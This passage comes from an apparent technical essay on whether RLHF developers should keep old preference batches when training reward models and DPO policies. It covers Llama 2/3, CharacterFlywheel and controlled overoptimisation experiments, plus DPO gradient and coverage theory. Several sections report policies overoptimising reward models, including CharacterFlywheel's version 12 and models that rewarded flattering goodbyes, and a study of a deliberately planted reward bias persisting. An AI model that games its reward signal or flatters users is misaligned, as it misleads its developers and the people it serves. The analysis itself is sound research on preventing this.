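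*Llama 2* also reports that the average response in the comparisons grew from 159 tokens in the first batch to 259 in the last. Annotators began with fairly simple prompts and moved to more complex ones. They also rated a growing share of pairs as nearly equal, because the newer models often gave two good responses.

This last change is a reason to keep older batches. A pair with an obvious winner is a more reliable training signal than a near-tie, and the early batches contained a larger share of such pairs. A developer who discards near-ties, as Llama 3's did, also loses more of each new batch as the models improve. But the reward model for a strong policy has to distinguish excellent answers from merely good ones, and training on old pairs with obvious winners may not improve its ability to do that.

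Meta trained Llama 2 reward models of several sizes on a growing pool of comparisons, and accuracy hadn't levelled off at any amount of data it tried. This is good evidence for collecting more comparisons but weaker evidence for keeping old ones, because each step added a newer batch and never removed an older one. Meta's test data also included 1,000 held-out examples from every batch. If Meta used this test data for these measurements, each new batch would have raised average accuracy partly by improving accuracy on test examples from the same batch, as happened in CharacterFlywheel.

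### Overoptimisation with pooled data

Training the reward model on every batch doesn't stop a policy from exploiting it. When Bai and colleagues compared versions of their online policy from different points in its training, the final reward model predicted much larger gains than crowdworkers' choices showed. Some of the gap arose because the reward model had scored single responses to conversations that other models had helped to write, whereas crowdworkers talked with the policies from start to finish. Errors in the reward model may explain some of the rest.

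Llama 2's developers checked for overoptimisation by scoring their policies with a second, more general reward model trained on varied public data. If a policy had learned to exploit Meta's own reward models, its scores from them should have kept rising while those from the general model stalled. The developers saw no such divergence and suggested that updating the models regularly may have helped.

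CharacterFlywheel ran into this problem. Nie and colleagues tracked how often a reward model preferred a new version's responses to the previous version's, with one win rate for conversations with users and another for internal conversations. They also tested each version on the public and measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth reflects how regularly people used the characters, and depth reflects how much the people who used them did so.

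| Version | Win rate, user conversations | Win rate, internal conversations | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 got the highest reward-model score on user conversations and the lowest on internal ones, and people who used it engaged with it less. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted to the reward model for user conversations. They were training their preference models on all the data collected so far, so a large pool of older comparisons was not enough to prevent this overfitting.

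Preference data may not have been the only cause. The team had also built models to predict users' reactions, such as whether they would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up. These models proved easy to exploit. For example, people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, so the models rewarded flattering goodbyes. Nie and colleagues cite version 12 as one reason they stopped using such predictions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning and used them only to help rank responses in rejection sampling.

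After version 12, the goal was to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally at about 60%. Version 14 exceeded that limit on user conversations but still had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 had also exceeded it and did well. A large gap between the two win rates seems to be a better warning sign than a high win rate alone, although version 12 is the only clear failure in the series.

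### Recent and old data for CharacterFlywheel's policies

Before reinforcement learning, Nie and colleagues used DPO as a small fix for urgent safety and style problems, accepting that the stored responses were off-policy. The DPO data combined a small set of comparisons on safety and image generation with preference data from Llama 3.1.

The Llama 3.1 pairs are an exception to the rule of using mainly recent data for DPO. They grew older with each version, but the team kept them to maintain scores on standard benchmarks, which the chat data wasn't designed to improve. The team didn't test DPO without them. Reinforcement learning followed DPO, so any harm from these old pairs may have been easier to correct than in Llama 3, where DPO was the last stage of preference training.

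For reinforcement learning, the team first used online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to pairs of responses that the current policy generates and a reward model ranks. They later switched to a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which learns from the scores of all the responses generated for a prompt, not just a chosen and a rejected one. In a public test of two models with the same starting point and training data, the GRPO model had 1.5% higher engagement breadth.

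The team also tested whether the age of the prompts mattered. Starting from the same model, they trained one policy on prompts from conversations with the latest version and another on prompts from conversations with earlier ones. The recent prompts gave 10.6% higher engagement depth and 1.6% higher breadth. This controlled comparison on real users is some of the strongest evidence in the study for training a policy on recent data. But both policies generated their own responses during training, so the result doesn't show how much old responses in preference pairs would hurt DPO.

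Old prompts may have done harm because each was an unfinished conversation containing the earlier model's responses, and policies tend to copy the style of previous turns. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues removed emojis from everything the reward model scored, so that emojis couldn't affect the score. The policy's average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the policy had learned to use more emojis from the conversations in its prompts, and they now clean the prompts before training.

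Fixing some faults in the reward model required new comparisons that targeted them. CharacterFlywheel's models often answered in English when users wrote in Hindi, and the reward model was biased towards the English responses. The team collected extra preference pairs to correct this bias and built finetuning and DPO data from failures in real conversations. The rate of responses in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

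## Cumulative and latest-batch reward models compared in a controlled experiment

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi ran the comparison that the production studies lack. They trained reward models on the newest batch alone, on all batches together, and on a mixture the size of one batch, then trained a policy against each reward model. Using all batches gave the best policies, but those reward models also had up to four times as much training data.

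### Measuring overoptimisation with a gold reward model

Overoptimisation begins when a policy's scores keep rising but its responses stop improving. To find that point, a researcher has to know the true quality of the responses at many stages of training, and asking annotators to judge them each time would be expensive.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the annotators with a large, fixed "gold" reward model. The gold model labels the comparisons used to train a smaller reward model, called the proxy, and later scores the policy's responses. Its scores are treated as the truth. Researchers usually choose a gold model much larger than the proxy so that the proxy can't capture it fully. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this mirrors real training, where human preferences are too complex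 for a reward model to capture fully.

Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the gold score:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\text{init}}$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The score rises and then falls. Proxies trained on more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation.

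The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is measured in nats, which are based on natural logarithms. At 50 nats, the log-probability of the policy's responses is on average 50 higher under the policy than under the starting model.

### The design

Wolf and colleagues finetuned a 410-million-parameter policy on instructions from AlpacaFarm, a dataset and simulation framework. Their gold reward model had 7 billion parameters. Most of their proxy reward models had 70 million, and some had 160 million.

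In each of the four iterations, the current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model supplied the preferences. The researchers then trained a new proxy from the same base checkpoint, with five passes over the data, and used it to train the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps. They set the penalty for moving away from the starting model very low, at $\beta = 0.0001$, so that policies could move far enough to overoptimise.

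The three rules for combining batches gave the fourth proxy different training data:

| Rule | Pairs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Latest only | 1,000 | The newest batch |
| Fixed-size sample | 1,000 | About 250 from each batch |
| Concatenation | 4,000 | All four batches |

To isolate the effect of the data, Wolf and colleagues restarted the policy from the same finetuned model in every iteration and trained it using only the newest proxy. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds, but the latest-only configuration with four because they had limited computing power.

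### Results for the three rules

In the first iteration, when there was only one batch, the policy's gold score fell below zero beyond about 200 nats of divergence. By the fourth, policies trained under all three rules kept positive scores at high divergence. Concatenation scored highest, with its lead mainly between 50 and 200 nats, and the fixed-size sample scored slightly higher than the latest batch. The ranking was the same in the second iteration.

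The gains shrank after three iterations for most methods. The proxy and gold scores moved closer together, but some overoptimisation remained after the fourth iteration under every rule.

Average scores can hide errors on the few responses that a proxy rates highest, which matter a great deal in policy training, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. On this measure, the latest-only proxies stayed close to the gold model throughout the final iteration. Policies trained against them still scored lower than those trained with concatenated data, so a close match between the distributions didn't guarantee the best policy.

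Concatenation's advantage may matter less to a developer who optimizes less strongly against the reward model. Choosing the best of $n$ responses produces a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats from the original policy. Llama 3's developers sampled 10 to 30 responses per prompt, which gives 1.4 to 2.4 nats. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for PPO, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence to achieve a similar improvement. But choosing from even 30 responses is still much weaker optimization than the long PPO runs in which concatenation performed better.

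### How much of the gain comes from having more data

The fixed-size sample helps separate the effect of the data's age from that of its quantity. In the fourth iteration, the sample had as many pairs as the latest batch, but about three quarters of them came from earlier iterations. Replacing new pairs with old ones did no visible harm and may have helped slightly. Going from the sample to full concatenation kept the same mix of ages but quadrupled the number of pairs, and brought a larger improvement. Much of concatenation's lead therefore seems to come from having more pairs.

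The sample's slight advantage over the latest batch is weak evidence that mixing old and new pairs helps in itself, especially with only four seeds for the latest batch. Anthropic's equal-size experiment, in which a mixture beat old comparisons alone, also suggests that mixing helps. A cleaner test would have trained the latest-only proxy on 4,000 new pairs. If that proxy had matched or beaten the one trained on concatenated data, the old pairs would have had no special value. But a developer deciding whether to discard old batches has already paid for those labels and would have to buy 3,000 more to train on that many new pairs, so the comparison that Wolf and colleagues ran is closer to the actual decision.

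Their batches may have been small enough to make extra data unusually valuable. Gao and colleagues found that proxies of any size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but training on the same data four times didn't. With 1,000 pairs per batch, the latest-only proxies never had 2,000 comparisons to train on, while the concatenated data reached that number in the second iteration. The threshold probably differs between set-ups, since the proxies in the newer experiment learned something useful from 1,000 pairs.

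More data also helps well above this threshold. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to train proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They chose the best of up to 8,192 responses by proxy score and recorded the highest average gold score they could reach. For $M$ comparisons, this peak closely followed

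$$a + b\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The pattern persisted when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. By this formula, cutting 300,000 comparisons to 50,000 costs about 80% as much gold score as cutting 6,000 to 1,000. Both cuts leave one sixth of the data, as a developer would by keeping only the newest of six equal batches. The benefit of quantity should therefore persist in larger projects. All these responses came from one fixed policy, though, so the formula takes no account of how a batch's usefulness changes with age.

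Quantity could also explain why the gains shrank, but so could repetition. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict what happens when a developer covers the same total distance in $k$ equal steps, with a fresh reward model for each:

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

If each policy continues from the last and the coefficients stay the same, the extra gain grows only with the logarithm of $k$. The table applies both formulas to four iterations with 1,000 new pairs each, and gives each iteration's share of the total gain after the first.

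| Iteration | Share predicted from the number of steps | Share predicted from the number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 50% | 51% |
| Third | 29% | 29% |
| Fourth | 21% | 20% |

Fresh reward models and larger datasets would produce almost the same pattern of shrinking gains, so the pattern doesn't show which of them caused the improvement. Fresh comparisons must have contributed something, because the latest-only policies also outperformed the first iteration without any increase in data.

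### Limits of the simulation

The gold model judges every batch by the same standard, so its old labels never go out of date, which favours concatenation. But human preferences can drift, and the experiment can't show how much old labels help once some of them contradict what the developer now wants.

Wolf and colleagues also trained every policy with PPO, so their results support keeping old comparisons for the reward model but don't show whether DPO should use them.

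The models were also tiny by current standards. Policy size may not matter much here, since Gao and colleagues saw similar amounts of overoptimisation with policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Reward model size matters more. With the 160-million-parameter proxies, concatenation with restarts was still the most robust choice, but some alternatives came much closer to it.

### Combining old reward models

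One such alternative keeps the old reward models instead of the old data. Wolf and colleagues averaged the scores of all the reward models trained so far, or took the lowest score, which penalises any response that gets a low score from even one model. They also tried averaging the models' weights to produce a single network.

With 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging scores or weights worked about as well as using the newest proxy alone. With 160-million-parameter proxies, both ways of combining scores improved considerably and approached concatenation by the fourth iteration. A developer with larger reward models might therefore preserve much of the value of old comparisons without retraining on them. However, combining scores requires running every proxy on every response during policy training, which means four networks by the fourth iteration, whereas averaging the weights leaves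 only one to run.

### Restarting or continuing the policy

The researchers also compared three ways to start each round of policy training: restarting from the original finetuned model, continuing from the previous policy, and interpolating between the previous policy's starting and final weights.

When training continued from the previous iteration's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second iteration, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to a loss of variety in the policy's responses after prolonged training, which left less room for improvement in later rounds. With the same sampling rule, policies that were restarted each time improved with every iteration. Interpolation gave steady average gains, but the most badly overoptimised seeds didn't recover. It worked better with the larger proxies, which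 probably did less damage in the early rounds.

Restarting gave the most reliable results, although it discards the previous round's policy training. Restarting may also make old comparisons more useful. A restarted policy begins with responses like those in the first batch and gradually moves towards newer kinds, so the reward model has to score both accurately. A policy that continues from the last round may rarely produce the older kinds. Wolf and colleagues compared their data rules only on restarted policies, so concatenation's lead could be smaller for a policy that continues.

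Llama 3's developers restarted too, but they usually applied the reward model to responses from the previous round's best policy. Their reward model therefore had less need to judge responses like those in the earliest batches.

### Other experiments with a full history

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) offers some support for keeping every batch. It reports a toy simulation in which the true quality of every output was known. The policy chose points in a ten-dimensional space, and a small neural network learned to score them, with five new examples added in each of 4,000 iterations. The policy didn't reliably reach the best point when the network trained on only the most recent 1, 50 or 500 examples, but it came close when the network trained on the full history.

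Even a memory of the latest 500 examples, which covered 100 iterations, wasn't enough. But the full history eventually contained 20,000 examples, so quantity may again explain part of the benefit. A larger network with a memory of only 50 examples also largely solved the problem, so discarding old data may do the most harm when the reward model is too small to represent true quality well.

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately trained a 7-billion-parameter model so that its better responses tended to contain the word "AI". A language model judged the responses on helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the pairs in the first batch, only the chosen response contained the word, while in 0.1% only the rejected one did. The reward model learned to favour the word as well as the quality of the response.

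Hahm and colleagues then added new comparisons to the old ones in each iteration, trained a new reward model on all of them and restarted the policy. In the second and third iterations, the policy's use of the word grew about as quickly as in the first. Growth was slower in the fourth and much slower in the fifth. By then the policies that supplied new responses used the word almost every time, so both responses in a new pair usually contained it. Such pairs did little to correct the bias directly, but they diluted the first batch, which fell from two thirds of the data in the second iteration to one third in the fifth. Response quality also improved more slowly in the fifth iteration.

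With cumulative data, a flaw from an early batch can therefore persist for several rounds. Dropping that batch might have weakened the bias sooner, but Hahm and colleagues didn't test this. Dropping it also might not have solved the problem. When they chose among the model's responses using outside reward models that had no preference for the word, the word still became more frequent, because the better responses were the ones that contained it.

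### The cost of retraining on growing data

Suppose every batch is the same size and training a reward model on one batch costs one unit. With cumulative data, the reward model in round $k$ costs $k$ units, and all the reward models up to that round cost

$$1 + 2 + \cdots + k = \frac{k(k+1)}{2}$$

Training on only the latest batch, or on a sample of the same size, takes $k$ units of compute over the same period, so cumulative training takes $(k+1)/2$ times as much in total.

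| Rounds | Last cumulative run | All cumulative runs | All latest-only runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 21 | 6 |
| 14 | 14 | 105 | 14 |

The difference is smaller if batches grow over time, as Llama 2's did, because the developer then reuses the smallest batches most often.

Reward-model training may also be a small part of the total compute. With Wolf and colleagues' settings, concatenation requires about 1,560 reward-model training steps over four iterations, compared with 625 for the latest-only rule. The policy needs 24,000 PPO steps under either rule, and it is a larger model that also has to generate responses, so saving about 900 reward-model steps is a poor reason to accept a worse policy.

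The computation needed to retrain on all the data matters more when a developer wants to update the models very often. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) studied a 9-billion-parameter policy at Google DeepMind, with up to 200,000 comparisons labelled by a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one of their methods, they collected 25,600 comparisons at a time, then retrained the reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarted the policy. They say that more frequent updates give better results but require more retraining.

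They instead updated the existing reward model after every 64 new comparisons, without going back over the old ones. The old comparisons still influence the reward model through its weights, and total computation grows only in proportion to the number of comparisons. Together with a way of choosing informative pairs and changes to policy training, this approach needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match a policy trained on 200,000 comparisons between the initial model's responses. The result shows that a reward model can benefit from earlier batches without retraining on all of them in every round. Because several things changed at once, it's unclear whether the reward model lost anything by not revisiting old data.

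## Why old pairs affect DPO differently from a reward model

Old comparisons helped the reward models in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, or at least did not visibly harm them. They may not help DPO in the same way, even though it uses the same loss with log-ratios in place of scores. A reward model only produces scores, whereas DPO changes the probabilities of responses, including many that no annotator has compared. Whether DPO learns better from pairs near the current policy depends on what happens to those probabilities.

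### When a pair's age wouldn't matter

There is a good theoretical argument that age alone is irrelevant. Suppose a great many annotators compare responses $y$ and $y'$. The share who prefer $y$ approaches $\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))$, and the DPO loss for that pair is lowest when

$$\beta\,\rho_{\pi_\theta}(y) - \beta\,\rho_{\pi_\theta}(y') = r(x,y) - r(x,y')$$

The model that wrote the responses doesn't appear in this condition. An older model would produce some pairs more often and others less often, which changes each pair's weight in the average loss. But if the policy can meet every condition at once, these weights make no difference. If chains of comparisons also connect all the responses, the only policy that meets every condition is the one Rafailov and colleagues derived, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$.

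This argument holds only if labels are unlimited, the pairs cover every response, the model is flexible enough to fit them all, and training continues until the loss reaches its minimum. Real projects meet none of these conditions. A prompt usually has one or two comparisons with a single label each, the same network weights produce every response, and developers stop training early.

Rafailov and colleagues advised developers to use the model that wrote the responses as the reference model. If that model isn't available, they recommended finetuning the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and a public safety dataset. After DPO, 55.4% of the model's responses were safe. Finetuning it on safe responses from the preference data before DPO raised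 the figure to 71.8%. Some of the gain probably came from the finetuning itself, which taught the model safe responses directly.

Llama 3's reference model was probably more similar to the models that generated the newest pairs than to those that generated the oldest, because its finetuning data came largely from the previous round's best policy.

### The DPO gradient

Let $u = \beta\,\rho_{\pi_\theta}(y_c) - \beta\,\rho_{\pi_\theta}(y_r)$ be the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. Let $\ell_c$ and $\ell_r$ be the policy's log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses. The reference model is frozen, so its own log-probabilities drop out when one differentiates with respect to the policy's parameters $\theta$, which leaves

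$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\nabla_\theta(\ell_c - \ell_r)$$

Gradient descent moves in the opposite direction, so it raises the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. The weight $\sigma(-u)$ is the probability that the policy's log-ratios currently assign to the wrong choice. It is 0.5 at the start of training, whatever the pair's age, and 0.1 once the log-ratios assign 90% probability to the right choice. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weight, their summarisation model began repeating single words.

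The weight shrinks but never reaches zero, so the loss on a pair with only one label has no minimum. Further training keeps widening the gap between that pair's two responses.

The gradient contains only the chosen and rejected responses. Its effect on other responses depends on how the policy's parameters link their probabilities to those of the pair. In the simplest case, each response has its own parameter $s_y$, and its probability is $e^{s_y}$ divided by the sum of these terms over all responses. The difference between the pair's log-probabilities is then $s_c - s_r$. A training step raises $s_c$, lowers $s_r$ by the same amount and leaves every other parameter unchanged. The other probabilities still change because all the probabilities must add up to one.

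### An old pair and a newer policy

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, A, B, C and D. An early model often wrote A and B, but the current policy, which is also the reference model, gives them a probability of only 1% each, with 58% for C and 40% for D. In an old batch, nine out of ten annotators preferred A to B, and nobody has compared either of them with C or D.

To fit this preference at $\beta = 0.1$, A's log-ratio must exceed B's by $\log 9 / 0.1$, or about 22. Gradient descent splits this evenly, adding 11 to A's parameter and subtracting 11 from B's. Before normalisation, A's weight grows by a factor of about 59,000, from 0.01 to 590, while C and D stay at 0.58 and 0.40.

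| Policy | A | B | C | D | Fitted probability that A beats B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 1% | 1% | 58% | 40% | 50% |
| After brief training (a gap of 4) | 7.0% | 0.1% | 55.0% | 37.9% | 60% |
| Fully fitted, gap split evenly | 99.8% | about 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 90% |
| Fully fitted, only B lowered | 1.0% | about 0% | 58.6% | 40.4% | 90% |

The last two policies have exactly the same DPO loss, although one almost always answers with A and the other almost never does, so we can't use the annotators' votes to choose between them. If people would choose C or D over A 73% of the time, the best policy under the original objective would give A a probability of about one in two million.

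A recent pair leaves less room for such a mistake. If nine out of ten annotators had preferred C to D, the same training would have raised C from 58% to nearly 100%. Of those 42 percentage points, 40 would have come from D and only 2 from responses the annotators hadn't compared with C.

DPO rarely goes as wrong as in the third row, because training with a small learning rate and few passes over the data usually stops well before it fits each pair fully. A term that rewards a high probability for chosen responses, like the one Llama 3's developers used, can also keep C's probability from falling if C is the chosen response in another pair. For the old pair itself, however, this term would raise A's probability even further.

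The effect of an old pair on the policy depends mostly on the other pairs in the training data. If the policy trains on both the old pair "A over B" and the new pair "C over D" and fits each to 90%, the probabilities of A and C rise by the same factor, and A ends at only 1.7%. This result is sensitive to how strongly annotators agree on each pair, and Llama 2's early batches had a larger share of pairs with an obvious winner. If 95% of annotators preferred A to B and only 80% preferred C to D, the old pair would need a larger gap than the new one, and A would end at 97.7%. A direct comparison between the two generations would remove this sensitivity. If 73% of annotators preferred C to A, fitting that pair as well would push A below one in a million.

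The example also depends on A starting at 1%. If A and B had each started at one in 400 million, the even split would have raised A to only about 0.015%. In this simple model, pairs from a fairly recent but different policy can therefore do more damage than very old ones.

Xu and colleagues give a related example in which probability moves to a response that was never compared. The reference model gives two responses 50% each and a third 0%. In the only preference pair, the first response is preferred to the second. A policy that gives the first response 10%, the second 0% and the third 90% fits this pair perfectly. In a small experiment with eight prompts and eight responses, they saw a milder version of this effect, where DPO raised the probability of one uncompared response from 11% to 23%.

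### Where the probability goes in a language model

A language model uses the same parameters for all responses, so training on an old pair doesn't necessarily make the model produce old responses again. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of an already unlikely response concentrates probability on the most likely outputs.

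The cause is how a model turns its raw scores for possible next tokens into probabilities. When training lowers one token's probability, it raises the other tokens' scores in proportion to how likely they already are, so the most likely of them gains most. In the four-response example, training on the chosen response produces an equal and opposite change, which cancels this effect. In real text, the two responses diverge after a few words, so training then adjusts predictions that follow different text, and the changes no longer cancel.

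The effect is stronger when the policy already gives the rejected response a low probability, as a newer policy often does with an old model's mistakes. An old pair could therefore make the current policy's most common answers even more common, whether or not they are good. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), which reviews several analyses of this problem, also reports that DPO often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response.

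Using recent pairs doesn't remove every problem of this kind. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that DPO can move probability from the chosen response to one with the opposite meaning, for example when a developer trains a model to refuse unsafe requests. This happens mainly when the chosen and rejected responses have similar internal representations in the model. Two responses from the same recent policy may well be more alike than two from different early models. Removing the pairs with the most similar responses prevented the failure, so developers may need to filter recent data too.

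### The same pair in a reward model

A reward model trained only on "A over B" can be as wrong about A and C as DPO. If it had a separate score for each response, all starting at zero, training would give A a score of 1.1 and B a score of −1.1, and leave C and D at zero. These scores imply that people would prefer A to C 75% of the time, but there is no evidence for that. DPO's log-ratios imply the same preference. A developer who fully maximised the penalised reward with $\beta = 0.1$ would also get the same policy as DPO, which gives A a probability of 99.8%.

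In practice, the developer applies the reward model to responses that the current policy has just produced. With 30 samples per prompt, the most that Llama 3's developers normally drew, the policy would produce A at least once 26% of the time. Even if the reward model picked A whenever it appeared, A would make up 26% of the finetuning responses for this prompt, not 99.8%. With 10 samples, it would make up 10%. Choosing the best of $n$ samples can multiply a response's probability by at most $n$.

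Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit, since each time the policy produces A and receives a high score, it becomes more likely to produce A again. But the policy has to sample A first, and the penalty for moving away from the reference model applies to those samples. In Xu and colleagues' small experiment, the reward model also gave high scores to some responses outside the data, but PPO kept their probabilities low and learned the best policy. The experiments on overoptimisation showed that long training can still exploit a reward model's errors.

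If the current policy never generates A or B, the reward model's scores for them don't directly affect the policy. But the reward model can still use anything general it learned from the old pair when it compares C with D. DPO has no separate reward model, so it has to learn from the old pair by changing the policy's probabilities of A and B.

### Response coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, worked out how much of the space of possible responses the pairs have to cover. They assume that the reference model writes the responses and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Training then yields a reward whose mean squared error on the reference model's responses is at most $\varepsilon$. For DPO, this reward is the implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the log-ratio plus a constant for each prompt.

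Their condition for DPO is global coverage. There must be a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that, for every possible policy $\pi$, prompt and response,

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

"Every possible policy" includes, for each response, a policy that always gives it, so the reference model must give every response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. If this condition holds, DPO's policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount proportional to $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

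Reinforcement learning with a reward model needs only local coverage, where the ratio has to stay below a constant $C_{\text{loc}}$ for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Song and colleagues also assume that the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, which developers can ensure by clipping them. The trained policy must do at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference model does. Its average score can be at most $2R$ higher, so the penalty can't exceed $2R$ either:

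$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}$$

The policy therefore can't leave the region where coverage is needed, and its shortfall is at most proportional to $C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. DPO's implicit reward isn't limited in this way, because the DPO loss evaluates the log-ratios only on stored responses.

Song and colleagues show that without global coverage, a policy can be infinitely bad even if its implicit reward is accurate on the stored responses. Their example has two responses that the reference model produces and one that it never does. The policy gives the first two slightly too little probability and the remainder to the third, so its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite.

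This is a worst case. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that it's unclear whether DPO would ever produce such a policy. A language model also gives every response some probability, so global coverage never fails completely, but the constant is too large for the guarantee to be useful. A single response with a log-probability of −40 makes $C_{\text{glo}}$ greater than $10^{17}$. The local constant is never larger than the global one, but it can also be very large.

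Song and colleagues kept the DPO loss on stored pairs but added a KL penalty on fresh, unlabeled responses from the policy. On summaries of Reddit posts, this raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut its divergence from the reference model from 69 to 49 nats. Part of DPO's weakness therefore seems to come from not using the policy's own responses during training. PPO still did better than this hybrid, so coverage may not be the whole explanation.

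#### Coverage over several rounds

The usefulness of an old batch depends on how well the model that wrote it covers today's policies. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, state that coverage has to be measured against the source of the data. A ratio like Song and colleagues' can be very large even between similar models, because small differences per token add up over a long response. Kim and colleagues use a less demanding measure based on the features of responses, so a new response can count as covered if the old ones vary in the same respects.

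They analysed a version of DPO that resembles latest-batch training. In each round, the current policy generates a new batch and DPO trains on that batch alone, with the original reference model. Once the batches are large enough, each round brings the policy closer to the best one, which makes its next batch more informative. Let $C$ be the coverage constant, $R$ the greatest distance the policy may have to travel and $\epsilon$ the remaining error in its parameters. Up to constants and smaller factors, the number of pairs needed is

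| Source of the pairs | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| The initial policy only | $C/\epsilon^2$ |
| The current policy in each round | the larger of $R^2/\epsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\epsilon)$ |

Once $\epsilon$ is small, cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many pairs, whether they come from the initial policy or are new. But poor coverage multiplies the total number of pairs needed when they come from the initial policy, and only a logarithmic term in that total when they are new.

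This is the closest thing to a theoretical case for the DPO half of the Llama 3 rule. It shows that a developer can discard old batches and still reach the best policy, but not that keeping them would hurt. If the developer trains on $k$ batches of equal size, the newest model's pairs make up only $1/k$ of the data, which can worsen coverage by a factor of up to $k$. But having $k$ times as many pairs normally reduces the squared error by the same factor. The two effects cancel, so a guarantee of this kind is no worse for cumulative data than for the latest batch.

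Kim and colleagues also describe a method that draws half its data from a fixed distribution chosen in advance to be as informative as possible. The method needs only two rounds and does not depend on how well the initial policy covers the best policy. Data from outside the current policy can therefore be valuable if it is varied in the right way, although nobody chose old batches for that purpose.

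The theory assumes exact labels and a policy class that contains the best policy. If old pairs harm DPO when there are plenty of new ones, it is probably because assumptions like these fail or because of how training works in practice.

### Shared parameters

Because a network uses the same weights for every response, training on one pair affects responses that aren't in the data, sometimes helpfully. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses described by 16 features and generated preference pairs from only half of them, leaving out the best response. DPO still raised the best response's probability, because the features it shared with the others indicated that it was good. In a second simulation, where the responses shared no features, DPO raised the average probability of the responses outside the data without any information about their quality. The four-response example is closer to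 this second simulation, so it probably overstates how little a real network can learn from an old pair.

Sharing can also do harm, even with unlimited data. Gopalan and colleagues show that when no setting of the weights fits every preference, DPO reaches a compromise that favors the most frequent pairs. In their example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. $\theta$ starts at 0, so all three are equally likely at first.

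If nearly all the pairs compare the first response with the third, DPO has to raise $\theta$ to make the first more likely than the third. This also lowers the probability of the second response, which is the best. With $\beta = 10$, the average reward falls from 1 to about 0.97. If the labels were the same but all three comparisons were equally common, DPO would lower $\theta$ and improve the policy.

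The choice of batches determines that mix. With six equal batches, five sixths of the cumulative pairs are old, and a policy that can't fit every pair may become less accurate on current responses in order to fit the old ones. A similar trade-off applies to a reward model that is too small. But if the reward model's scores are accurate, reinforcement learning optimises the average reward of the policy's own responses. In Gopalan and colleagues' analysis, that average then never falls below its starting value. They studied policies that stay close to the reference model, so the size of the effect at $\beta = 0.1$ is uncertain.

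### Implicit and explicit rewards

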